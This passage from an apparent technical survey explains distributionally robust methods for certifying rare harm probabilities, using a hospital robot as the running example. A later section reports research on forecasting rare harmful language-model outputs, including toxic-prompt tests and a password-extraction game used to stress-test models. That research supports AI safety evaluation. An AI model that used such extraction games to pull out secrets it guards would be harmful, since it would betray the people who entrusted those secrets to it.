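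Their portfolio experiment used ten assets, 2 to 20 sources, and adjustments that were linear or quadratic in the outcome. Wherever they could compute the exact worst case, the bound from quadratic adjustments was within 23% of it. Bounds from methods that merged the sources into a single set exceeded it by at least a third, and by as much as 101% for small samples. With 20 sources, the quadratic bound was about 52% below the merged ones.

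A second experiment tested decisions for a coffee shop that had five weeks of reliable sales data for one product and long but partly corrupted histories for four others. Each of the five products served in turn as the one with little data. The intersection method gave the lowest cost on new data every time, while pooling all the records lost money every time. In a third experiment, a neural network trained on noisy summary statistics had roughly half the excess loss of networks trained with only one of the sets.

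For certification, the chief danger is that the sources may contradict each other. If the sets have no distribution in common, at least one radius is too small, and the worst case is meaningless. Deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard in general, and the approximation can return an ordinary number even when it is empty. In the portfolio and coffee experiments, Şen and colleagues chose radii large enough for every set to contain one common distribution. This rules out contradiction but does not ensure that the sets contain the deployment distribution. Combining sets also increases the chance of error. If each of two sets misses the true distribution in 5% of campaigns, their intersection may miss it in 10%.

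### When the system changes its surroundings

Hakobyan and colleagues assume that obstacles do not react to the robot, but people react to how it behaves. If it always stops for them, they may start stepping in front of it.

Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, allow the ambiguity set to vary with the decision x:

$$\min_x\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

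Their examples include demand that depends on the seller's price and road links that are less likely to fail after a disaster if a planner has reinforced them.

Suppose the engineer tested the robot at 1 metre per second and wants to run it faster in the hospital. People would have less time to move away, and she judges that each extra metre per second can shift the margins by up to 0.04 metres on average. At v metres per second, the upper probability of contact is 0.30% + 2% × (v − 1), which is 1.3% at 1.5 metres per second and 2.3% at 2. With a harm level of 1.5%, she can allow up to 1.6 metres per second.

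If she had used a fixed radius of 0.02 metres, the bound would have been 1.3% at every speed. A program that minimized delivery time subject to that bound would choose the highest speed the motor could reach, where the radius is least adequate. A larger fixed radius doesn't solve the problem, because it may rule out safe speeds and still be too small for the fastest one.

Checking one fixed design is no harder than before, since 𝒫(x) is then an ordinary ambiguity set. Choosing x is harder. Luo and Mehrotra derive finite programs for five families of sets, including moment, Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets, but the programs are generally non-convex and need global optimization. They only briefly discuss how to estimate the set's dependence on x, which is what a certifier most needs. In the robot example, the speed limit depends entirely on the figure of 0.04 metres. A set that depends only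 on the current speed also doesn't cover people who change their habits over months, because their behaviour depends on everything the robot has done so far.

### When a few cases can be anything

Huber's contamination model fits when the engineer expects the hospital to resemble the hall except in a small fraction of episodes, about which she knows nothing. If at most 1% of episodes are arbitrary, the upper probability of contact is 0.99 × 0.30% + 1%, or about 1.30%.

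If the loss has no upper limit, such as the cost of an injury, the same model gives an infinite worst case for any positive contamination fraction. Chen and colleagues avoid this by confining the contamination to the bulk set, the bounded region mentioned earlier. They use one part of the data to define a score for how unusual an outcome is, such as its distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance. They use the scores of the remaining data to choose a threshold so that the region contains at least 1 − γ of the true probability with the stated confidence. The worst case for the contaminated fraction ε is then the largest loss inside the region.

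Outcomes outside the region still contribute to the expected loss. Chen and colleagues bound their contribution by assuming that the average of the loss raised to some power s > 1 is finite in deployment. If t is the probability of landing outside, the extra term is at most

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell^{\,s}]\big)^{1/s}\;t^{\,1-1/s}.$$

For example, with s = 2 and t = 4%, it can be a fifth of the root-mean-square loss. The formula depends on a moment of the loss under the deployment distribution, which nobody can estimate from the tests. So Chen and colleagues describe their certificate as a structural decomposition when no deployment samples are available.

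For a harm that has never occurred, considering only outcomes inside the region can be misleading. All the robot's margins lie between 2 and 8 metres, so a region fitted to them excludes contact, and the worst case inside it is 0. An engineer who reported only this part would certify a contact probability of zero. The whole risk is in the term for outcomes outside the region. The indicator of contact never exceeds 1, so that term is at most the probability of landing outside. With γ = 4.3%, the value found earlier for a thousand held-out episodes, and 1% contamination, this bound is 5.3%.

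Chen and colleagues tested the method's decisions in an inventory problem with five products and occasional surges in demand. The method gave the best trade-off between average cost and variability when 10% or 20% of the test cases were surges, but a large ε made it too cautious when there were none. They also used it to predict house prices in western California from data on the east. Its mean absolute error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method, and its worst 2% of errors were about 10% lower on average.

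In a third test, a classifier sorted online comments into two classes. The comments fell into 16 groups by label and by the identities they mentioned. Ordinary training classified 89.1% of all comments correctly but only 2.2% in the worst group. A method that guards against changes in the mix of groups raised the worst group to 45.6%, and adding contamination raised it to 51.6%, with 82.8% correct overall. This worst-group accuracy was clearly better than that of the other methods, but still close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

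For the housing test, ε was chosen by holding out whole geographic blocks within the eastern data. This is a sensible way to imitate a shift when past environments are available, but a new region may differ from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other.

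## Choosing a system on the same data that certify it

All the bounds so far assume that the engineer chose one robot before she tested it. In practice she would compare several versions of its software and keep the best. Suppose the robot in the test campaign was the best of 100 versions, all tested in the same thousand situations. Its clean record is then weaker evidence of safety, and the 0.30% bound no longer holds.

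### The optimizer's curse

Suppose all 100 versions have a contact rate of 1%. They average ten contacts per thousand episodes, but some record fewer by chance. If their results are independent, the best version records only about three, so an engineer who trusted its record would estimate a contact rate of 0.3%. Kuhn and colleagues credit the name "optimizer's curse" for this effect to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

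The curse doesn't require a biased test. Let L(x) be the true expected loss of version x, let L̂(x) be an unbiased estimate of it, and let x̂ be the version with the lowest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(\hat x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\min_x \hat L(x)\big]\;\le\;\min_x L(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat x)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because the lowest estimate never exceeds the estimate for any version. On average, the winner's score is therefore no higher than the best version's true loss, and the winner's true loss is no lower than that.

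The same problem affects certificates. A robot with a contact rate of 0.5% has a 0.67% chance of completing a thousand episodes without contact. Among 100 such robots with independent results, there is a 49% chance that at least one has a clean record, and the engineer would certify that robot at 0.30%.

### Paying for the search

She can correct for the search with a union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M versions gets an error level of β/M, the chance that any of the M bounds is wrong is at most β. The bound for a clean record becomes

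$$1-\left(\frac{\beta}{M}\right)^{1/N}.$$

With M = 100, β = 5% and N = 1,000, this is 0.76%. It grows slowly, with the logarithm of M, so ten thousand versions give 1.21% and a million give 1.67%. The results need not be independent, but the correction is larger than necessary if the versions behave almost identically.

The versions are hard to count if the engineer writes each one after seeing where the last one failed, because M then has to include every version she might have written had the results been different. A controller with continuously adjustable settings has infinitely many possible versions, so the formula gives no useful bound.

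She doesn't need to count the versions she tried if she certifies on fresh data. If she freezes the chosen version and runs a thousand new episodes, and they are all clean, the bound is 0.30% however she searched. She could also split the original thousand, choosing on 500 episodes and certifying on the other 500, which gives a bound of 0.60%. That is lower than the union bound for 100 versions, and it would still be lower if she kept only 395 episodes for certification.

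But a good robot can fail a fresh test by bad luck. One with a contact rate of 0.05% has a 39% chance of at least one contact in a thousand episodes. If she then revises the robot and tests again, she has started another search and must divide β among the attempts. Allowing for five attempts raises the bound to 0.46%, even if each attempt uses new episodes.

DRO can cover the whole search with one set, because a set that contains the true distribution P bounds the expected loss of every decision. If the set contains P with probability at least 1 − β, then

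$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]\le\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,Z)]\ \text{ for every } x\Big)\;\ge\;1-\beta.$$

The words "for every x" are inside the probability, so the bound holds for all decisions at once, including the one with the lowest worst case. If a method guarantees the bound only for each decision separately, it can be wrong in a different 5% of campaigns for each decision, and searching for the lowest bound tends to select a decision whose bound is wrong. The likelihood set used for the 0.30% bound guarantees each decision only separately.

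Suppose the engineer can tune only the robot's speed, and each setting shortens every margin by a known x metres. The 95% Wasserstein ball of radius 0.43 metres bounds the contact probability by 11.2% at x = 0 and by 15.0% at x = 1. The bounds for all values of x hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so she can search through infinitely many speeds and still rely on the bound for the one she chooses.

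This does not extend to different versions of the software. A new version produces a different margin in the same situation, so a set of margin distributions for one version gives no information about another. She needs a set of distributions over the situations themselves, meaning where people walk, how bright the light is, and what the sensors return. She then loses the small Wasserstein radius that came from reducing each episode to its margin.

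How much this loosens the bound depends on how finely she has to describe a situation. Suppose ten types of situation were enough to determine whether any given version ends in contact. Each version would then be harmful in some subset of the ten types, and there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets. A likelihood set of radius ln(1,024/β)/N gives valid bounds for all of them at once, and its bound for a clean record is 0.99%, however many versions she tries. Ten types would hardly be enough for a real robot, though, and with 100 types the bound rises to 7.0%.

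| Method, β = 5%, clean record | Search it covers | Upper probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh campaign of 1,000 episodes | Any | 0.30% |
| 500 episodes to choose, 500 to certify | Any | 0.60% |
| Union bound | 100 versions fixed in advance | 0.76% |
| Likelihood set over ten types of situation | Any, if the types determine contact | 0.99% |
| Wasserstein ball over margins | All speed settings | 11.2% at the tested speed |

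If tests are affordable, fresh data are clearly better for certifying one robot. The ambiguity set is more useful for repeated choices, for example if the robot adjusts its speed at every site and nobody can run a new test campaign each time. For losses that change smoothly, Gao's theorem offers a compromise in which the radius grows with the square root of the number of adjustable parameters.

### The harm bound as a design constraint

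So far the engineer has computed a bound for each design and compared the results. She can instead put the harm level into the search itself and look for the cheapest design that meets it:

$$\min_x\; c(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}P(\text{harm under }x)\;\le\;\alpha.$$

This is a distributionally robust chance constraint. Charnes and his co-authors studied the ordinary version, which uses a single distribution, starting in 1958. The robust constraint's requirements depend on the family of sets.

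For a KL(Q‖centre) set, as the two-outcome equation showed, it is an ordinary chance constraint under the centre at a stricter level α′. Hu and Hong (2013) proved this in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Rahimian and Mehrotra report similar results for other φ-divergences. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives the level as

$$\alpha'=1-\inf_{0<s<1}\frac{e^{-r}s^{1-\alpha}-1}{s-1}.$$

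For α = 1% and r = 0.01 nats, the best s is about 0.155, which gives the same 0.16% as that equation. Any other s gives a stricter level, such as 0.146% at s = 0.1, so stopping the search early is safe. If the ambiguity set is centred on the empirical distribution, a thousand test episodes may include at most one contact, instead of the ten that an ordinary 1% constraint allows.

A campaign with no recorded harm satisfies this constraint at every radius, since such a set excludes unseen harm. Optimization makes the problem worse, because the cheapest design may pass within a centimetre of people in every episode, and the constraint would accept it as long as no episode ended in contact. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024), which calls α′ the perturbed risk level, explicitly assumes that the centre covers every outcome possible under the other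 distributions in the set.

*Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) also works from historical data. According to Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, Jiang and Guan's later papers replace the empirical centre with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each observation into a small bump. If the engineer uses normal bumps with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the centre's contact probability is 0.02% and the robot passes, but at 1.5 metres the probability is 0.19% and it fails. The width of the bumps therefore needs as much justification as the radius.

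For a moment set, Cantelli's bound must be at most α. Rearranging σ²/(σ² + μ²) ≤ α gives

$$\mu\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma.$$

At α = 1%, the mean margin must be at least 9.95 standard deviations from contact, compared with 2.33 if the margin were normally distributed. The robot's standard deviation is 0.75 metres, so it would need a mean of about 7.5 metres. Its mean is 5 metres, so it fails. The constraint is convenient for design, though, because it is convex when the margin is a linear function of the design variables, and standard software can then find the cheapest design efficiently.

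For a Wasserstein set, the constraint is the earlier condition on the αN episodes nearest to harm:

$$\alpha\times(\text{their average distance to harm})\;\ge\;\varepsilon.$$

At α = 1%, the robot passes for any radius up to 2 centimetres. Covering sampling error with a ball that contains the true distribution would require a radius of 43 centimetres.

### Why the exact version is hard to optimize

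Checking a finished design only takes sorting. In a search, however, the distances change with the design, and so does the list of nearest episodes. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann avoid trying every possible list by adding a threshold distance t and a shortfall sᵢ for each episode. The constraint becomes

$$\alpha N t-\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\;\ge\;\varepsilon N,\qquad \mathrm{dist}_i(x)\ge t-s_i,\qquad s_i\ge 0.$$

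For the robot at α = 1%, t = 2 with no shortfalls gives 10 × 2 = 20, exactly enough for a radius of 0.02.

Episodes that end in harm cause the difficulty, because their distance to harm is 0 however bad they are. Suppose the margin scale continues below 0, as for the single-peak bound, and one episode has a margin of −4 metres under design A and 2 metres under design B, so its distances to harm are 0 and 2 metres. If the margin is linear in the design, the design halfway between has a margin of −1 metre and a distance of 0, which is below the 1-metre average of the distances under A and B. Two acceptable designs can therefore have an unacceptable one between them.

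To handle this, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each episode, indicating whether the design leaves it in harm. That makes it a mixed-integer program, with a thousand such variables for the test campaign. Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently derived a similar formulation. In the worst case, solution time grows exponentially with the number of episodes. Most of this difficulty would remain without robustness, since an ordinary chance constraint on the same data also needs a thousand yes-or-no variables. The Wasserstein set adds 1,001 continuous variables and about as many constraints, which are much easier to handle.

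### CVaR as a substitute

The usual way to avoid the yes-or-no variables is to constrain CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. When the loss is the negative of the signed margin, a CVaR of at most 0 means that the probability of harm is at most α. Keeping the worst-case CVaR over the set at or below 0 therefore guarantees that the chance constraint holds for every distribution in the set. This CVaR constraint is also convex when the margins are linear in the design.

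In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann show that the CVaR constraint differs from the distance condition only in using signed distances, so an episode 1 metre inside the harmful region counts as −1 instead of 0. They describe this as crediting the worst case with fictitious savings in transport cost.

The two constraints therefore agree if no test episode ends in harm under the optimal design, or if α is at most 1/N.

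Suppose another version ends four episodes in contact, each with a margin of −1 metre, while its next six episodes are at 2 metres. With ε = 0.01 metres, the worst case moves five of those six to contact, so the upper probability of harm is 0.9%, which meets a harm level of 1%. The CVaR substitute rejects this version because its ten worst margins add up to −4 + 12 = 8 metres, less than the required 10. The rejection is unnecessary if all contacts are equally harmful, but easier to defend if a more negative margin means a harder collision.

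No convex substitute does better than CVaR while treating all episodes alike, as Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann prove. A substitute with a separate weight for each episode can be exact, but finding the right weights is as hard as the original problem. Xie writes the exact constraint itself as a CVaR condition:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}+\mathrm{CVaR}\big(-\text{distance to harm}\big)\;\le\;0,$$

where the CVaR is over the worst fraction α of the test data. For the robot with ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 2 = −1, which passes. The condition is exact because it uses unsigned distances, and for the same reason it isn't convex. For moment sets with a known mean and variance and a single linear limit, by contrast, the convex substitute is always exact.

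With several hazards, the engineer could instead give each one its own share of α, using a union bound over hazards rather than versions. This works badly when hazards coincide. Suppose two limits always fail together, with probability 0.8%. The probability of harm is then 0.8%, which is within a harm level α of 1%. But at least one limit has a share of 0.5% or less, so the method rejects the design. CVaR can accept such a design, but it can also reject designs that the split would accept, if their violations are rare but large. Neither method is always better over Wasserstein sets.

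Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, trained decision rules under Wasserstein chance constraints, one for choosing which power plants to switch on and another for assigning staff to shifts. When the test data came from the training distribution, the robust rules were more cautious than necessary. Under distribution shift, they left much less demand unmet and cut total costs by up to 76.5%, compared with rules trained to imitate past optimal decisions. The imitation rules were trained without the constraints, so the figure overstates what the ambiguity set alone contributes.

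### Designing from sampled constraints

The scenario approach dispenses with the ambiguity set. The engineer treats each recorded episode as a constraint and finds the cheapest design that is safe in all N of them. Calafiore and Campi developed the theory in the 2000s, and Campi and Garatti published an exact bound in 2008. If each episode's safety condition is convex in the design, the cost is convex and the design has d adjustable parameters, then under mild conditions

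$$\Pr\big(\text{true harm probability of the chosen design}>\alpha\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

The right side is the probability of fewer than d contacts in N episodes when the contact rate is α. The engineer therefore gets the binomial bound for a campaign with d − 1 contacts, even though her design had no contacts. With one parameter and a thousand episodes, the 95% bound is the usual 0.30%. It rises to 0.47% with two parameters and 1.69% with eleven. A union bound over ten settings for each of eleven parameters would give 2.8%, and it would cover only those settings.

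The theorem needs independent episodes but no radius or ground metric, so it is an attractive way to design and certify on the same data. However, it does not account for distribution shift or near misses. The cheapest design will often be exactly at the limit of safety in several episodes. A Wasserstein constraint with a small α would reject many such designs, because their nearest episodes are at distance 0. Requiring safety in every recorded episode can also be expensive, since one freak episode may rule out an otherwise good design. Extensions of the theory let the engineer discard some episodes in exchange for a higher bound.

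Convexity is the more serious restriction. Whether a robot touches someone is rarely a convex function of the settings in its software, and almost never of the weights in a neural network. A network also has far more weights (d) than the campaign has episodes (N), and the formula gives no bound once d exceeds N. The engineer can still use a robust constraint or a scenario program to find a promising controller, but she then has to freeze it and certify it on fresh episodes.

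## How small a harm probability can be certified

After a thousand fresh episodes without contact, the engineer can certify that the frozen robot's probability of harm is at most 0.30%. For a large fleet, a manufacturer might want a bound of one in a million. More testing lowers the bound for the test hall, but it does not shrink the radius that allows for distribution shift, and that radius can keep the upper probability of harm far above one in a million.

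### The floor under a fixed radius

The upper probability of harm over a total variation set is never below the radius δ, even if the centre rules harm out. A KL(centre‖Q) set has a similar floor of 1 − exp(−r). A KL(Q‖centre) set has no fixed floor, but its bound falls very slowly as the centre becomes safer:

| Probability of harm under the centre | Total variation, δ = 0.01 | KL(centre‖Q), r = 0.01 nats | KL(Q‖centre), r = 0.01 nats |
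|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% | 1.35% | 0.82% |
| 1 in a million | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.08% |

In the last column, the centre becomes a million times safer and the bound falls by a factor of ten. For small probabilities, the two-outcome KL equation is close to

$$q\left(\ln\frac{q}{p}-1\right)=r,$$

so to bring q down to one in a million at this radius, the engineer would need a centre probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. No test or model could support such a figure.

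Suppose a Wasserstein set has radius ε and every data point is within distance D of a harmful outcome. Moving a fraction ε/D of the probability to harm then shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. The new distribution is still in the set, so the upper probability of harm is at least ε/D. For the robot, D is at most 10 metres, so a radius of 1 centimetre gives an upper probability of at least 0.1%, even if the robot stayed 10 metres from people in every test.

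If outcomes have no upper limit, the floor falls with distance, but much more slowly than the tail of a typical centre. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) proves that, for order-2 sets of radius ε around a standard normal distribution, the worst-case probability of a convex event at a large distance d falls no faster than ε²/d². For example, the normal distribution gives a value above 10 standard deviations a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, but with a radius of 0.01 standard deviations the worst case is 3.6 in a million. At 20 standard deviations, the normal probability is about 3 in 10⁸⁹ and the worst case is 0.45 in a million.

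Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, find the same behaviour for heavy-tailed centres, whose tails fall like a power of the loss x. With the ground metric |xˢ − yˢ|, the worst-case probability of a loss above x behaves like ε/xˢ for large x, provided that the centre's tail falls faster than 1/xˢ. The analyst's choice of s therefore determines how fast the worst-case probability falls, and data about the centre's tail will not change that rate.

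A radius that covers only sampling error does shrink with more data, but the floor can still be high. For K possible outcomes at most D apart, Subramanyam and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β if its radius is

$$D\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(N+1)+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The floor on the harm probability that can be certified is the radius of the ambiguity set divided by D. Both scale with the distances, so rescaling the distances doesn't change the floor. With two outcomes, contact and no contact, the floor after three million episodes without contact is 0.23% at 95% confidence. A bound computed directly from the count of those episodes is 0.0001%.

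### Working backwards from one in a million

The engineer can also start from the harm level she wants and calculate what each method requires:

| Method | Requirement for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|
| KL(Q‖centre), centre probability of 1 in 10 million | Radius of at most 0.0000014 nats |
| Total variation, same centre | Radius of at most 0.00009 percentage points |
| Wasserstein set around the test campaign | Radius of at most 2 micrometres |
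| Mean of 5 metres and known variance | Standard deviation of at most 5 millimetres |
| Counting at 95% confidence | About 3 million episodes without contact |

The KL radius allows almost no shift. If 10% of the hall's episodes were in dim light, raising that share to 10.05% in the hospital would use up the whole radius. The centre probability also needs evidence, and showing by testing that the contact rate in the hall is at most one in 10 million takes about 30 million episodes without contact. That is ten times as many as certifying the hall directly at one in a million would take, and the extra testing allows the share of dim-light episodes to rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

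A radius of two micrometres is just enough to move one episode in a million from 2 metres to contact. Rounding a margin to the nearest centimetre typically changes it by over a thousand times as much. If the radius also had to cover sampling error, the engineer would need about 46 trillion episodes, based on the inequality that gave 0.43 metres for the test campaign.

Direct testing is far less demanding but still slow. At ten minutes each, three million episodes take 57 years of robot time, or about seven months with a hundred robots. Even a robot ten times safer than the target would have only a 74% chance of completing all three million without contact.

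### Small distances and large gaps in the tail

The required radius shrinks with the harm level, so no single radius is small enough for every rare harm. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove a version of this for AI systems that receive a score on each input for how close they come to failing. They compare the score that one input in n exceeds in testing with the score that one in n exceeds in deployment. For any small κ and any gap g, they show that every sufficiently large n allows a test distribution P and a deployment distribution Q with

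$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\kappa,\qquad W(P,Q)\le\kappa,$$

although the one-in-n score is at least g higher in deployment. The proof builds a mixture:

1. Under P, a fraction exp(−t) of inputs scores above t, so the one-in-n score is ln n.
2. Q mixes P with a copy of P whose scores are all higher by ln n + g. The copy has weight 2/n.
3. At least 2 in n deployment inputs therefore score above ln n + g, so the one-in-n score is at least that high.
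4. Moving a fraction 2/n of the probability by ln n + g costs 2(ln n + g)/n, which bounds the Wasserstein distance.
5. Q is at most 1 + 2eᵍ times as dense as P, and it exceeds P only at scores above ln n + g, where Q has probability of at most 3/n. The KL divergence is therefore at most (3/n) ln(1 + 2eᵍ).

Both bounds go to zero as n grows. When n is a million and g is 10, the KL divergence is at most 0.000032 nats and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.000048, but scores above 23.8 are about 44,000 times as common in deployment as in testing.

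The proposition fixes κ before choosing n, so it leaves open whether a small enough radius works for one known deployment size. The table of requirements shows that such a radius does work, if anyone can justify it. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly concede that their construction does not show that every estimator fails at a fixed size or rule out an extremely cautious forecast.

### Forecasting the worst score

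Schwarzer and Niekum were examining a forecasting method from Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The method takes the highest scores in an evaluation and plots them against the logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed each one. It then fits a straight line,

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score}>t)\approx at+b,$$

and extends it to estimate the one-in-n score as −(ln n + b)/a. This gives a forecast even if no test input caused a failure, which is the engineer's situation.

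To test the forecast on real inputs, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 toxic prompts people had sent to chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The smallest and largest errors came from the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, but the error didn't rise or fall steadily with parameter count in either model family.

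These factors overstate the typical error, because each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was least accurate. The evaluation was also very small, at 44 prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to a similar score for one model, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecast was slightly too high on average. The 44-prompt experiment is good evidence that the method can fail badly on natural prompts, but it doesn't show how often the method fails with a large evaluation.

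One cause of failure is a rare kind of input that the evaluation missed. Suppose one in 10,000 episodes is of a dangerous kind. A thousand test episodes will include none of these about 90% of the time, while a million episodes in deployment will include about a hundred. If the common episodes carry no information about the rare ones, fitting a better curve to the same data won't help.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast more accurate. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords in a game where users try to extract a password from a language model, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count as evidence the earlier runs on those prompts,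 which had left the models producing mostly asterisks.

The training is promising for repeated forecasts, but it does not produce an upper bound because it penalizes overestimates as much as underestimates. It also needs sets of inputs as large as those in deployment, including rare kinds of input.

### Limiting how much more common an event can become

An engineer can avoid the floor by limiting the density ratio instead of an average. If no event is more than M times as likely in deployment as under the centre, then

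$$q\le Mp.$$

The bound now falls in proportion to p. With M = 10, a centre probability of one in 10 million is enough for a bound of one in a million. The cap also excludes the mixture in the proof above, because its ratio is about 44,000 in the example.

Rényi divergences lie between KL and a strict cap. For an order a above 1, the divergence is

$$R_a(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{a-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)^{a}\right].$$

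Raising the ratio to a power makes large ratios expensive even for rare outcomes. As a approaches 1 the divergence becomes KL, and as a grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends sets of this kind for uncertainty about tails. Hölder's inequality gives a simple bound for a set of radius r:

$$q\le\left(e^{r}p\right)^{(a-1)/a}.$$

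For order 2, the bound therefore falls at least as fast as the square root of p, and higher orders come closer to proportionality.

Because a higher order admits fewer distributions at the same radius, a fair comparison makes each set just large enough to include the same shift. Suppose the share of dim-light episodes rises from 10% in the hall to 50% in the hospital, and the centre's probability of contact is one in a million. The exact worst cases are:

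| Set | Radius that includes the shift | Upper probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖centre) | 0.51 nats | 5.2% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.02 nats | 0.13% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.53 nats | 0.0016% |
| Density-ratio cap | M = 5 | 0.0005% |

The capped figure is exact if every contact happens in dim light. The other figures are higher because their sets also allow contact to become much more common for reasons unrelated to lighting.

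The engineer can measure the share of dim light at both sites with a few hundred episodes. But to justify M = 5 for contact, she also has to show that nothing else about the hospital makes contact more likely. If the relevant situation occurs once in a million episodes, comparing its frequency at the two sites would take tens of millions of episodes. A Rényi radius is just as hard to estimate. If contact rose from one in a million episodes to one in a thousand, the increase would add 1 to the average squared ratio, but a log of a thousand hall episodes would almost certainly contain no contact.

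Like KL(Q‖centre), both approaches give a bound of 0 when centred on the empirical distribution of a clean campaign. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) criticizes divergence sets for this limitation. The engineer should instead apply the cap to an upper bound on the hall's contact rate. With M = 5 and a target of one in a million, she would need about 15 million clean episodes.

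For risk scores, Schwarzer and Niekum offer a weaker condition on the tail alone. If scores above every high threshold are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in testing, an analyst can allow for the shift by forecasting for ρn inputs instead of n. With ρ = 10, she would forecast for ten million inputs instead of one million. The forecast may still be wrong because of the line or the sample.

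### Limiting every movement

A Wasserstein set of order ∞ also removes the floor, because no probability mass can move farther than the radius. In the earlier braking example, margins could shrink by at most 0.1 metres in the hospital, so three million hall episodes, all with margins above 0.1 metres, would support a bound of one in a million for the hospital. For risk scores, the same condition limits the change in every one-in-n score to the radius, which rules out the large gap in the proposition.

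The evidence for this limit has to come from physics or engineering, such as a guaranteed sensor accuracy or a measured maximum braking distance. An average over past sites is not enough, because a single movement larger than the limit violates the assumption.

Small changes in how often each kind of episode occurs can also violate the movement limit. Suppose the true share of hall episodes with a margin of 2 metres is 1%, and none have margins between 2 and 4 metres. If the share at 2 metres rises to 1.01% in the hospital, the extra episodes must come from at least 2 metres away, so a radius of 0.1 metres is too small. The engineer would have to add a separate allowance for changes in frequency, and a total variation allowance would bring back a floor on the harm probability that can be certified.

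### Sampling dangerous situations

Rare-event sampling reduces the testing needed by making dangerous situations common in the tests and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose the robot can contact someone only when a person steps out in front of it, and this happens in one episode in 1,000. The engineer can stage 3,000 such episodes with a dummy. If none ends in contact, the 95% upper bound on the probability of contact given a step-out is 0.1%. Multiplying by 1/1,000 gives a bound of one in a million per episode, with a thousandth of the episodes that direct testing would need.

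This is the most practical of the alternatives, but it depends mainly on its first premise, that step-outs are the only important cause of contact. If other causes produced a contact once in 100,000 episodes, the true rate could be 11 times the bound. She would need incident records and a hazard analysis to support that premise, and the staged step-outs would have to resemble those in the hospital. Estimating the frequency of hospital step-outs to within about 20% takes roughly 100 observed step-outs, or 100,000 ordinary hospital trips. She would also have to set aside part of the error level for uncertainty about that frequency.

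Importance sampling applies the same correction inside a simulator by weighting each run. Multilevel splitting restarts simulated runs from the points where they came closest to harm, so that a very small probability can be estimated as a product of larger ones. Subramanyam and colleagues object that such methods need a distribution from which to generate new observations. A simulator supplies one, but if it makes detection failures ten times too rare, a million runs will repeat the error. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This objection is stronger for a capable AI agent than for a robot facing a dummy.

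Ahn and colleagues use importance sampling with a Wasserstein set, first to find how far the harmful region must expand and then to estimate the centre's probability of the expanded region. Their estimate becomes relatively more accurate as the event becomes rarer. The worst-case probability takes less computation to find with this method, but it still has a floor of roughly ε²/d².

### Extrapolating from near misses

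Extreme-value methods need no additional failures, but they assume that the pattern among near misses continues up to the point of harm. In the test campaign, 20% of episodes had a margin of 4 metres or less, and 1% had 2 metres or less. If the share falls by the same factor of 20 over the next 2 metres, the contact rate is 0.05%. This is lower than the 0.30% from counting but still 500 times the target.

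The estimate is fragile because it depends on the square of the share at 2 metres, for which the engineer has only ten episodes. A 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which gives contact rates from about 0.01% to 0.17%. The straight line also fits her data poorly, since it predicts about 45 episodes at 3 metres or less and she saw ten.

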